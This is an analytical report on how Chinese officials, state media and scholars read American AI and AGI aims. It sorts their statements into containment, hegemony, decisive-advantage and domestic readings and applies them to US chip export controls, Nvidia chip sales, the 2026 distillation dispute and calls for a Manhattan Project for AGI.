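# How Chinese officials and experts interpret American AGI ambitions

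## Who speaks for China, and four ways to read American aims

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Since then, American officials, company leaders and policy writers have talked more openly of artificial general intelligence as the prize in a contest with China. Chinese officials, journalists and scholars have had to explain American aims to their own public and to foreigners.

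Chinese officials and experts do not all explain American AGI ambitions in the same way. A government that thinks a rival wants to slow it down has good reason to build its own chips and be patient, but patience looks dangerous if it thinks the rival is about to gain an irreversible lead. Telling which belief a Chinese text expresses takes care, because the key technical term has two meanings and much of what foreign media quote as China's view comes from people who do not speak for the government.

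### AGI in English and in Chinese

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *tongyong* ("general" or "general-purpose") modifies the whole phrase *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"). The term can therefore describe an AI that is merely versatile, whereas English puts "general" next to "intelligence", which suggests something like a human mind. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term covers a broad search for more widely capable systems, which might fall short of human ability, equal it or surpass it. Hannas and colleagues preferred the translation "general AI", the word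 order that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence uses in its English name.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translated as "AGI", the phrase suggests that the leadership had joined a race for human-level machines, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points to a *People's Daily* article published a couple of months later. The article referred to the meeting, contrasted general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks, with specialised AI, which does one, and described the general kind as in its "early stages". ChatGPT was a few months old when the Politburo met, so the leaders may have had chatbots in mind, but AGI was also widely discussed in the field at the time. The phrase alone doesn't show whether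 they expect human-level AI. When Chinese writers discuss OpenAI's stated goals, the context usually makes clear that they mean AGI in the American sense.

### Whose words count

Specialists rank Chinese sources by the institution behind them. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China Strategic Perspectives*, developed such a ranking to judge how close Beijing was to using force in a crisis. The same ranking applies to statements about chips, though harsher wording there should not be read as a step towards war.

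The Party's general secretary, who is also state president, speaks with the most authority, followed by other Politburo members and then ministers. Officials vet these leaders' words and any translation before Chinese media publish them, so the published text gives the agreed position. The official summaries of Politburo meetings, known as readouts, deserve similar weight. Neither source includes the arguments that came before the agreement, and the wording is often general enough to fit several interpretations.

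Ministries come next. A formal Foreign Ministry statement outranks anything its spokesperson says, and answers to reporters at the regular briefing rank lowest. Wording can also change in translation. On 5 June 2026 a reporter asked the spokesperson Mao Ning about Western claims that the AI race had become a Sino-American struggle for supremacy. The *Beijing News* (新京报), in *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (2026), quoted her reply as 人工智能不是大国的专利, literally "AI is not the patent of great powers", where "patent" is an idiom for an exclusive privilege. The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026), says AI "should not be owned by major countries" and describes the question only as "a query related to the global AI race".

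Briefing answers show what the ministry is willing to say publicly, but they reveal little about how officials judge American motives in private. Officials who give mild answers may hold harsher views. In *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, Swaine studied reactions to the Obama administration's turn of military and diplomatic attention towards Asia in 2011 and 2012. Swaine found only a handful of comments from official or near-official Chinese sources, and the official ones were largely restrained. About a hundred pieces from lower-ranking sources were generally more critical. Swaine thought it very likely that most senior officials had instructions not to comment.

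In the press, an article's byline matters more than which outlet publishes it. Unsigned editorials and "commentator articles" in *People's Daily* represent the views of the newspaper and, through it, the Party's Central Committee. Signed articles in the same paper do not, and Xinhua commentary usually does not. Articles under collective pen names such as Zhong Sheng (钟声), which sounds like "voice of the centre", fall somewhere in between. Swaine first classed these as quasi-authoritative but later as the upper end of non-authoritative, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017).

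An article's rank is easy to misjudge. *在AI领域筑墙设垒，美国困住的是谁？* (2026), which attacked American barriers in AI, appeared in the *People's Daily* Overseas Edition (人民日报海外版) under a news-feature heading. The menu on the newspaper's website lists editorials, commentator articles and Zhong Sheng as separate columns, so a foreign headline that began "*People's Daily* says" would overstate the article's rank.

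State-media commentary is still good evidence of which arguments editors want to spread and whom they want to reach. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that Zhong Sheng pieces on tariffs in 2025 cited American experts and American economic history partly to influence debate in the United States.

Researchers at state institutes, such as those of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, work closer to government than most academics and may know what worries officials. Their articles are not policy, though, and what they tell foreigners warrants extra scrutiny. FPRI (2011), testimony published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes how Chinese information officials craft different narratives for domestic and foreign audiences and coordinate with the policy experts who often talk to foreign media. An English-language interview with such an expert may be both honest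 analysis and a message meant for foreign audiences.

University scholars are further from government and can draw finer distinctions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for American Studies gave an interview to Guancha (观察者网) in August 2026, published as *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026). In Cai's account, the first Trump administration restricted particular companies and deals, the Biden administration targeted the whole chain of inputs behind frontier AI, and the second Trump administration has made AI part of a worldwide technology diplomacy. Cai described the American AI Initiative of 2019 as an effort to maintain US technological leadership, with no policy directed specifically at China. The talk of chasing and blockading Chinese industry comes from the interviewer's introduction. The interview shows what a specialist can respectably argue on the record in Chinese, but it is not evidence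 that anyone in government agrees.

Foreign reporters have often quoted nationalist commentators first, but these commentators deserve the least weight as evidence of policy. *Global Times*, the best-known outlet, belongs to *People's Daily* but is a commercial paper and does not speak for its parent. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early pieces of this sort indicate domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure. If a story later disappears, its author went too far.

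Censorship affects what everyone below the top leaders publishes. A week before Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017, a leaked order reportedly required Chinese media to use only Xinhua's reports on relations with the United States and forbade unauthorised criticism of Trump. A quiet spell in the press may therefore reflect an instruction. Censorship also affects how foreign ideas reach Chinese readers. *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), published by Huxiu (虎嗅网) in October, is a translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Eric Schmidt, Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen describe the United States and China as two AI empires. In a preface, the translators warn that classing China as an empire carries Western ideological bias and ask readers to read critically. They then recommend the essay as a guide to what Western countries may do next. An outsider cannot tell whether the translators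 believed the warning or needed it to publish.

### Containment and hegemony before AI

Two Chinese words appear often in commentary on American AI policy, and both have a history outside it. The first, *ezhi* (遏制), means containment. Xi Jinping used it himself on 6 March 2023, when he met political advisers from the business world during the annual session of China's top advisory body. He told them that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round 遏制、围堵、打压 (containment, encirclement and suppression). CCTV (央视网) published the Chinese readout containing these words that night as *正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), and the Party's own site, 共产党员网, carried the same text under the same title (2023). Xinhua's official English version, *Xi calls for guiding healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2023), states that these countries have "contained, encircled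 and suppressed China in an all-round way".

That English text is dated 8 March. A release for foreign media from the state broadcaster's CCTV+ service, which PR Newswire (2023) distributed on 7 March, covers the same meeting but does not mention containment or the United States. The remark was public, since it was in the Chinese press and American newspapers had already translated it. But someone who read only the early English release would have thought the speech was about private business.

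Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, called the remark unusual for a leader who had generally avoided criticizing the United States directly in public. According to McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, Xi was accusing Washington of trying to isolate China and hold back its development. Xi was explaining five hard years to an audience of entrepreneurs, and he listed the pandemic and a slowing economy alongside foreign pressure. The readout does not mention chips or AI. It is the strongest available evidence that China's leader saw American policy in general as containment, but it does not show what he thought about AGI.

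*Baquan* (霸权), hegemony, is an older charge, and Beijing has also made it against countries other than the United States. In 1978 it accused Vietnam of seeking "regional hegemony" in Indochina with Soviet backing, as Godwin and Miller recount. *Jishu baquan* (技术霸权), technological hegemony, narrows the accusation to dominance through technology; some writers prefer *keji baquan* (科技霸权), which also covers science. The two charges already appeared together in the material that Swaine collected in 2012, in which most commentators said that the United States wanted to counterbalance China to preserve its own dominance, and only a few pointed to American domestic politics. So when the same words appear in an article about AI, they may reflect fresh analysis or habit, and readers have to judge which from the surrounding argument.

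### Four readings and how to recognise them

Chinese explanations of American AI policy fall into four broad readings. The wording in the right-hand column below is a starting point for identifying each reading, but an argument that makes the same point in other words also counts.

| Reading | Aim it attributes to the United States | Evidence in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | To hold back China's development | 遏制, 围堵 or 打压 with China as the object; a claim that a measure exists to slow Chinese companies or research |
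| Hegemony | To keep American primacy over all countries, including control of technology, standards and rules | 霸权 or 技术霸权; a claim that other countries also lose their freedom of action |
| Decisive advantage | To gain an AI lead so large that rivals could neither resist it nor catch up | A claim that the lead would widen by itself or become irreversible |
| Domestic and commercial | To serve company profits, deregulation or party politics | A beneficiary inside the United States whose gain explains the policy |

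The containment and hegemony readings are the hardest pair to tell apart, and it usually helps to ask who the victim is. Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026), a repost of a China News Service text, describes AI as America's strategic tool for maintaining global hegemony and lists data plunder and a monopoly over rules among the methods. It describes the whole world as the victim, so it is a nearly pure example of the hegemony reading.

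Decisive advantage is the strictest of the four readings, since a wish to win or to stay ahead is not enough. The idea is familiar in China, where the State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of a "first mover advantage" (先发优势). Hannas and colleagues take this to imply an ever-widening gap, because AI may help to build better AI. A Chinese writer who said Washington wanted such a gap would meet the standard. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a signed commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) accuses the United States of withholding its best models from foreigners to create a "technology gap" (技术鸿沟) and preserve its advantage. This is close to decisive advantage, but Hu does not suggest that the gap would become impossible to close, so it fits hegemony by restricted access better. Hu also offers a containment reading, writing that some American politicians see Chinese AI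 as the chief challenge to their country's technological hegemony (科技霸权) and demonise it to justify further containment (遏制).

Other texts contain none of the four readings. On 14 September 2026, after several American AI executives had called for slower development and one of them had warned of a Chinese lead, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Guo complained about conduct but attributed no aim to Washington, so a reader who classifies the remark as a claim about containment is adding a motive he did not state.

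### One sentence, classified

In *携手反对人工智能霸权行径* ("Jointly oppose hegemonic conduct in AI"), an article for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, Li Yan (李艳, 2026) discusses distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic had accused three Chinese firms of distilling its models on an industrial scale, and the White House took up the complaint in April. Li gives a three-part explanation of American motives. The last part is that American political and business forces are manufacturing a "security threat" to try to press their country's parties into a consensus and so legitimize the technological containment of China (对华技术遏制).

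This is the containment reading, because the sentence names the containment of China as the purpose of the whole manoeuvre. It also mentions American party politics, but Li treats consensus between the parties as a means to containment. Had Li written that politicians raise the Chinese threat to win elections, the domestic reading would come first. The opening part of the sentence leans towards the hegemony reading. The aim there is to weaken the global influence of Chinese AI by blaming its progress on theft, and a fight over influence in third countries belongs under hegemony.

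In the surrounding paragraphs, Li traces the affair to American anxiety about losing "AI hegemony", which makes containment a means to a larger end. Li also describes a commercial motive, saying that the panic of the leading American AI companies is real because a single training run now costs them hundreds of millions of dollars while Chinese developers give their models away. Li never suggests that the United States is close to a lead that China could not overcome.

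Li's article is signed, so it does not represent the Party's position, even though it appeared in *Qiushi*. But Li cites a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, who called the distillation accusations a typical act of AI hegemonism (人工智能霸权主义). That phrase is better evidence of how the government sees Washington's aims than Li's own analysis is.

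## Export controls on chips and the charge of containment

When Chinese writers accuse Washington of technological containment, they are usually referring to chips. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them partly with American equipment, so the US government can restrict who buys them. It has used that power in stages since 2019, and China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry have responded to almost every one.

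### From one company to a whole country

In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The listing applied only to Huawei and its affiliates.

The Biden administration's rules of 7 October 2022 restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to any Chinese buyer, civilian or military, as well as sales of the equipment China needs to make such chips itself. One measure cut China off from certain chips made anywhere in the world with American equipment (Reuters, *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls*, 2022).

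Mao Ning responded for the Foreign Ministry the next day. The Independent quoted Mao as saying that "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony" the United States was abusing export controls "to maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, went further and described a "well-calculated and systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". It attributed this description to "officials and experts" together, so it is unclear whether any official had used the word "contain".

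The following week, the news agency AFP asked Mao to comment on the White House's new national security strategy, which gave priority to "an enduring competitive edge over the PRC". In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (2022), Mao objects to a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" and says the two countries share responsibility for peace and prosperity. An enduring edge is close to what the decisive-advantage reading describes, but Mao does not suggest that Washington wants a lead that China could never close.

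Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that the original rules allowed. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and to more manufacturing equipment and software.

### Tightening and loosening in 2025

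Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China remained shut out. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

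Dropping the rule did not please Beijing for long, because the Commerce Department also warned companies in May 2025 against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The warning first applied "anywhere in the world", but the department soon softened the wording. On 19 May China's Commerce Ministry said that the revised text was still discriminatory. It also warned that American efforts to contain and isolate other countries would hurt American industry, according to the technology outlet TMTPost (Li Dan, 2025). Later that week, in a statement carried by China Daily (2025), the ministry said that the United States was depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI, and accused Washington of abusing export controls "to restrain and suppress China".

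The ministry named two victims in one statement, one that fits the containment reading and one that fits the hegemony reading. It had some reason to name both, because a warning against buying Huawei chips reduces Huawei's sales and also leaves a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf with fewer chips to choose from.

Chinese officials made the charge of containment most clearly that September, when the Commerce Ministry opened an investigation into American measures on Chinese chips. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation* said the measures "constitute containment and suppression of China's development in high-tech industries", and gave advanced computing as one example. The same month, Washington put more Chinese companies on the Entity List. The ministry's reply, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*,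 complained of "unilateralist and bullying practices", a criticism of how the United States acted more than of what it was trying to achieve.

China's Ministry of Commerce objects to the purpose and scope of American export controls, not to export controls as such. In October 2025 China announced its own controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened a 100% tariff and controls on critical software in return. The ministry called the American reaction a "textbook 'double standard'" and described China's controls as a normal refinement of Chinese law. Much of its dispute with Washington depends on whether the American controls really have a military purpose.

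Meanwhile the Trump administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's chip sales to China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to allow them again, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, though a generation behind the company's best. DW reported that Nvidia could sell only to "approved customers" and that the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. A White House spokesperson said the government would collect its share as an import tax when the chips came in from Taiwan. Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively".

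The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would let its companies buy the H200. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025* (2025), Guo replied that China had noticed the reports and "always advocates" mutual benefit through cooperation. He did not explain why Washington had changed course.

The Commerce Ministry had been similarly mild a month earlier, when the United States suspended for one year a rule extending its controls to companies majority-owned by sanctioned firms. MNI's *US-CHINA*, a market bulletin, noted that Beijing had sought the suspension in the talks between Xi and Trump, and that the ministry welcomed its benefits for stable supply chains. The ministries usually accuse Washington of wrongdoing when it tightens controls and talk of cooperation when it loosens them, so their statements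 are a better guide to the state of negotiations than to any settled view of American aims.

### The position in late 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A company in Shanghai, for example, can train a model on Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre. In June, responding to an American move against purchases through overseas subsidiaries, He Yongqian of China's Commerce Ministry said that Washington had repeatedly used national security "as a pretext" and destabilised the semiconductor supply chain (CGTN, 2026).

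On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face extra licensing because the department thinks chips sold there may end up in China. Washington still bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China itself.

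The Chinese answers grew sharper within a week. On 12 November a reporter asked Mao about reports that a Chinese university had bought H200s despite the controls. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that Mao denied knowing about the case and opposed the "unjustified" suppression of Chinese institutions. The next day Bloomberg asked whether the curbs then under discussion would breach the trade truce. According to TMTPost's *外交部：中方一贯反对滥用出口管制措施，扰乱全球产供链的稳定* (2026), Mao criticised the abuse of export controls and urged both sides to carry out what their leaders had agreed, but would not say that the curbs would breach the truce.

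The ministry was more direct once the rule was out. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that American practices "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides" and unjustifiably suppress China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

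Neither answer mentioned American domestic politics. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another version of the Reuters report, described a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The rule also appeared as Trump was leaving to meet Xi, and the article noted that he often takes punitive steps on technology before such meetings. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), drawing on CNN, described divisions over chip sales that had led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to challenge Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. These circumstances explain the rule's timing better than a wish to hold China back does, though they don't disprove such a wish.

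### Cai Cuihong's account

In an August 2026 interview, Cai Cuihong gives a more careful history than either ministry. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, published the interview in English as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai thinks the last three administrations all saw China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI but tried to control different things.

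In Cai's view, the first Trump administration asked "who might obtain a given technology", while Biden's officials paid more attention to "what determines the ceiling on capability". Biden's officials found control points all along the supply chain, in chip design, wafer fabrication, software tools, high-bandwidth memory and model training.

The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies that bear directly on national security. Cai objects that the boundary of the yard "kept expanding" as officials restricted first chips and then equipment, software and memory.

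Cai sees a shift in Trump's second term from denying China technology to competing for dominance over the global AI ecosystem. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to allies and partners as a package. Cai finds the new policy more discretionary and more "transactional", but does not think Trump's repeal of some of Biden's AI orders eased the contest. Judged by who the victim is, this part of Cai's account moves from a charge of containment towards one of hegemony, because the competition is over whose technology other countries use.

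Cai is also unusually frank about the results of the chip controls. They failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026, though Moonshot conceded in its technical report that K3 trailed the strongest American models. Cai does not accept that pressure automatically makes China stronger. Companies face higher costs before they find substitutes, and if they only duplicate one another's work or settle for inferior replacements, the pressure could "entrench the technology gap". Cai believes Washington's greatest fear is that Chinese developers will stop chasing closed American models and build a worldwide ecosystem around open models.

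A paper Cai wrote with Wang Biye, then a master's student at Fudan, is much harsher. *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("The 'Warfare' Strategy in US Technology Competition with China", 2025) argues that Washington is fighting a technology war to preserve its hegemony. Cai and Wang call American spending on research, education and manufacturing the defensive side of this war. For the offensive side, they borrow four strategies from Robert Pape and Thomas Schelling, American theorists of military coercion. They leave out decapitation and intimidation, which they think states seldom use in technology competition.

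| Strategy | What it does in war | What it does to Chinese technology | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition (消耗) | Wears down the enemy's resources | Restricts investment, students and research exchange | One-year visas for Chinese students in science and engineering |
| Denial (拒止) | Weakens the enemy's ability to fight | Keeps core technologies out of Chinese hands | Cancelling Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell to Huawei in 2024, after Huawei launched a laptop with AI functions |
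| Punishment (惩罚) | Inflicts pain until the enemy loses the will to fight | Closes markets so that Chinese firms lose the incentive to compete | Rejecting China Mobile's application to operate in the United States after eight years |
| Risk (风险) | Threatens an escalation that could get out of control | Turns a one-country campaign into an encirclement by allies | The "Chip 4" semiconductor grouping |

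Cai and Wang's scheme works best for denial, which is what an export control does, and worst for risk. In Schelling's theory, risk puts pressure on an opponent because neither side can be sure of stopping the escalation, and a semiconductor supply group hardly has that effect. Cai and Wang write as if American officials had based the measures on these strategies, but they quote no American official who says so. The military vocabulary is therefore better treated as their own way of sorting the measures.

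Cai and Wang state explicitly that the offensive measures are meant to contain (遏制) China's technological development and that this containment serves American hegemony. They also come closer to the decisive-advantage reading than the ministries do. They argue that new technologies, including AI, let a leading country pull further ahead by speeding up its research in other fields, and that Washington wants to widen its technological gap with China. They do not say that Washington expects the gap to become permanent.

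### Sullivan's large lead and the narrow slice

The best American evidence for the containment reading is a speech that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave to a technology conference on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules. Sullivan said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

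A country that wants the largest possible lead has a reason both to speed itself up and to slow its rival down. The new rules targeted the rival, and they covered civilian buyers as well as military ones. If the Biden administration had cared only about weapons, it could have kept to restricting named military customers. American officials replied that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry made such customers too hard to separate from the rest.

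In American journalism, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also describes Biden's chip policy as containment, and attributes it partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The article, which argues against talk of a race, says this belief gained influence mainly after ChatGPT appeared, so the belief can explain little about the earlier controls of October 2022. But if the article is right about the later updates, some American officials did have decisive advantage in mind, and China's ministries either missed this or chose not to discuss it when they made their standard complaints about hegemony and suppression.

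Washington has always denied that it wants to hold back China as a whole. In April 2023 Sullivan said that the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology", were based on national security and were not the technology blockade that Beijing alleged. China could still buy most kinds of chips, and trade in most other goods continued. These points are a better reply to Xi's charge of all-round containment than to the complaint about AI. Controls on a few products can still do wide damage if every developer of advanced models needs those products, and civilian companies lose access even if the controls have a military purpose.

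The expanding yard that Cai describes is weaker evidence of a widening aim than it looks, because several of the additions closed gaps in an existing policy. The 2023 update covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the old limits, and the 2026 remote-access rule covered chips that Chinese companies could rent but not import. If Washington's aim all along was to keep China from training frontier models at scale, the list could grow without that aim changing. This would still be containment of one important capability, but the chip rules give much less support to the claim that Washington wants to stop China from developing.

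### Why Washington sold the chips, and whether the charge can fail

Selling China the H200 seems inconsistent with trying to slow Chinese AI, if that is what the United States wants. Chinese sources had an explanation before the sale, and part of it came from the Americans.

In July 2025, defending the resumption of H20 sales to China, Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China a reason to build its own. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 that summer, and the *Financial Times* reported that senior leaders had found Lutnick's remark insulting. By December, Sacks said that China had worked out the strategy and was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips,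 according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

In the interview, Cai gives the commercial side of the same explanation. Nvidia and similar companies fear that a ban will speed up the Chinese search for substitutes and reduce their revenue and influence over standards, so they want controls on only the best products. Cai notes that Anthropic, by contrast, has publicly supported strict controls. In March 2026, *Global Times* ran two headlines along these lines. One quoted an expert who saw "rising anxiety over lack of sales" behind reported American plans to cap H200 exports, and the other quoted an analyst who said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

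On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited bills in the US Congress that would require location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster then said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. The bills gave the suspicion some basis, but they didn't show that tracking had already been built in, and the regulator published no technical evidence with its summons. Engineers could in principle settle the charge by examining the chips.

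The dependence explanation is harder to test. If refusing to sell chips and selling them are both containment, nothing Washington does could count against the charge. Cai and Wang's paper has the same fault when it discusses people. It describes American visa restrictions as an attempt to weaken China's supply of talent, and easier immigration for skilled workers as an attempt to absorb other countries' talent and so preserve American hegemony.

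The dependence explanation is stronger on chips, where it makes a specific prediction. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's processors give Huawei less business, so a sale can help Chinese AI developers today while slowing the Chinese chip industry. If Washington intended this, it should have sold China older processors while withholding its newest ones and its chipmaking equipment, and it did. Releasing the equipment as well would have been evidence against the explanation.

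The drawback of this success is that the meaning of "containment" has shifted from keeping computing power away from Chinese AI developers in 2022 to keeping those developers as customers by the end of 2025. A wish for foreign customers fits the hegemony reading just as well, and the US government's 25% cut looks more like commerce than containment or hegemony.

Cai's interpretation changed with the evidence. In the 2025 paper, Cai predicted that the technology war would escalate in Trump's second term, including through tougher export controls. The H20 ban of April 2025 matched that prediction, but the later sales did not. By August 2026 Cai was describing a contest over the global ecosystem and a president who makes deals. The two ministries never explained the sales in public, so they had no public explanation to revise when the November rule came.

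### The distillation dispute

Chip controls limit how much computing a Chinese developer can buy. Distillation lets the developer get more out of the computing it has, and in 2026 the US government began to treat distillation as a threat too.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already complained, and that Kratsios doubted whether the copied abilities would hold up as detection improved. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported that on 24 April Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop its "technological coercion". Cai's colleagues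 at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance described the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about Chinese open-source models.

The argument grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of sanctioning Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds". It called the charges "AI hegemonism", the phrase Li Yan quoted in *Qiushi*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In its introduction to the translation, CSET points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, yet also argued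 that distillation was widespread in both countries.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The agencies alleged "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" and said the companies had routed requests through several pathways to get around American terms of use, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* reported. Mao replied that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance.

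The Commerce Ministry's 9 September response, which the newsletter Sinocism translated as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), is the fullest official account of American motives in the dispute. The ministry said the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

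That comparison leaves out the advisory's main point, which is permission. Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access under terms that restrict using the outputs to build rival models. An American company that distils an open Chinese model therefore normally has permission. The ministry replied that the American terms themselves were unfair, especially where they exclude users by geography. The two sides thus disagree about whether the owner of a powerful model should be able to set such rules at all, as well as about whether companies broke them.

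The ministry attributed several aims to Washington, chiefly technological hegemony (科技霸权) and a "monopoly on computing power", a phrase that links the distillation charge to the chip controls. It also said that the advisory tied "the interests of certain companies and capital" to national security. The ministries had hardly used this domestic and commercial explanation in their answers on chips. The ministry did not claim that the United States was seeking an unbeatable lead.

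The ministry mentioned containment only at the end of its statement. It recalled that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and said that China was willing to discuss distillation there, but would retaliate if Washington used the issue to "contain and suppress" (遏压) Chinese AI companies. It called the accusation itself hegemony and used the word containment only for sanctions that Washington had so far only threatened.

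## Calls for an AGI Manhattan Project, Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Besides using export controls to hold a rival back, Americans made one proposal and launched two projects between November 2024 and November 2025 to speed up their own AI. The proposal and one of the projects invoked the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Most Chinese writers saw all this as a familiar effort to stay ahead rather than a bid for a decisive advantage.

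| Project | What it is | Who pays | Is AGI the stated goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project-like program", November 2024 | An advisory commission's proposal to Congress | Congress, if it adopted the idea | Yes |
| Stargate, January 2025 | A private company building data centres for OpenAI, launched at the White House | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX | Indirectly: it builds infrastructure, but for a company that aims to create AGI |
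| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science | The federal government, with contributions from companies | No |

### The 2024 recommendation

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. Its twelve members come from both parties, and they can advise Congress but not spend money or direct agencies. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve approved, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

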